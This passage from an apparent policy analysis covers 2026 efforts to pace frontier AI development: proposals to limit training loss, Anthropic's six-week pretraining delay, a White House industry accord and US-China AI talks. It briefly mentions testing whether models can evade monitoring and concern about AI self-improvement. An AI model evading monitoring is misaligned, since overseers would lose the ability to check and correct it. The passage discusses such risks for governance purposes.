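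They still favour Pachocki's proposal as a start. An overhang does harm overall only if the later burst of progress does more harm than the delay did good, and developers might lift the limit gradually. Kaplan would keep loss as a measure and add a score for finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators inside the companies would verify the figures. Developers would find it harder to game all of these measures at once, but each added measure would give competitors more to argue over before they sign a standard.

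In late November, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks without waiting for a standard, citing concern about self-improvement. Even the low estimate of the gap with China is about four months, so a six-week delay risks little.

### What governments have agreed

The White House has mostly encouraged restraint within companies and growth outside them. After the September essay, Leicht reported that President Trump had shown no interest in pacing. On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026) reports that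 the signatories regard the accord as "morally binding" and that it leaves room for later legislation.

Officials presented the Accord as an alternative to rules. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." TechSpot (2026) reports in *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* that Trump also backed more data centres at the same event.

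None of the Accord's reported terms limits research, training or the speed of either, although combining fast construction with oversight of laboratories resembles the separation view. The Accord's value lies in what companies might add to it. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argues that common limits on perplexity would further the companies' promise to develop safety standards. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the six companies have until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Those auditors could eventually check compute disclosures or a limit on loss if assigned to do so.

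Talks between the United States and China have produced even less that an inspector could use. After a summit in September, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed the channel, which could let one government warn the other about an accident like the one at Hugging Face before anyone mistook it for an attack.

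Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control". US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement after the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

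Both countries could follow a rule about military decisions and still improve their algorithms as fast as they liked, because the rule restricts how armed forces use AI. Neither the Accord nor the talks sets a definite limit on algorithms. Anthropic's six-week delay, which no government required, restrained algorithm development more than either did.
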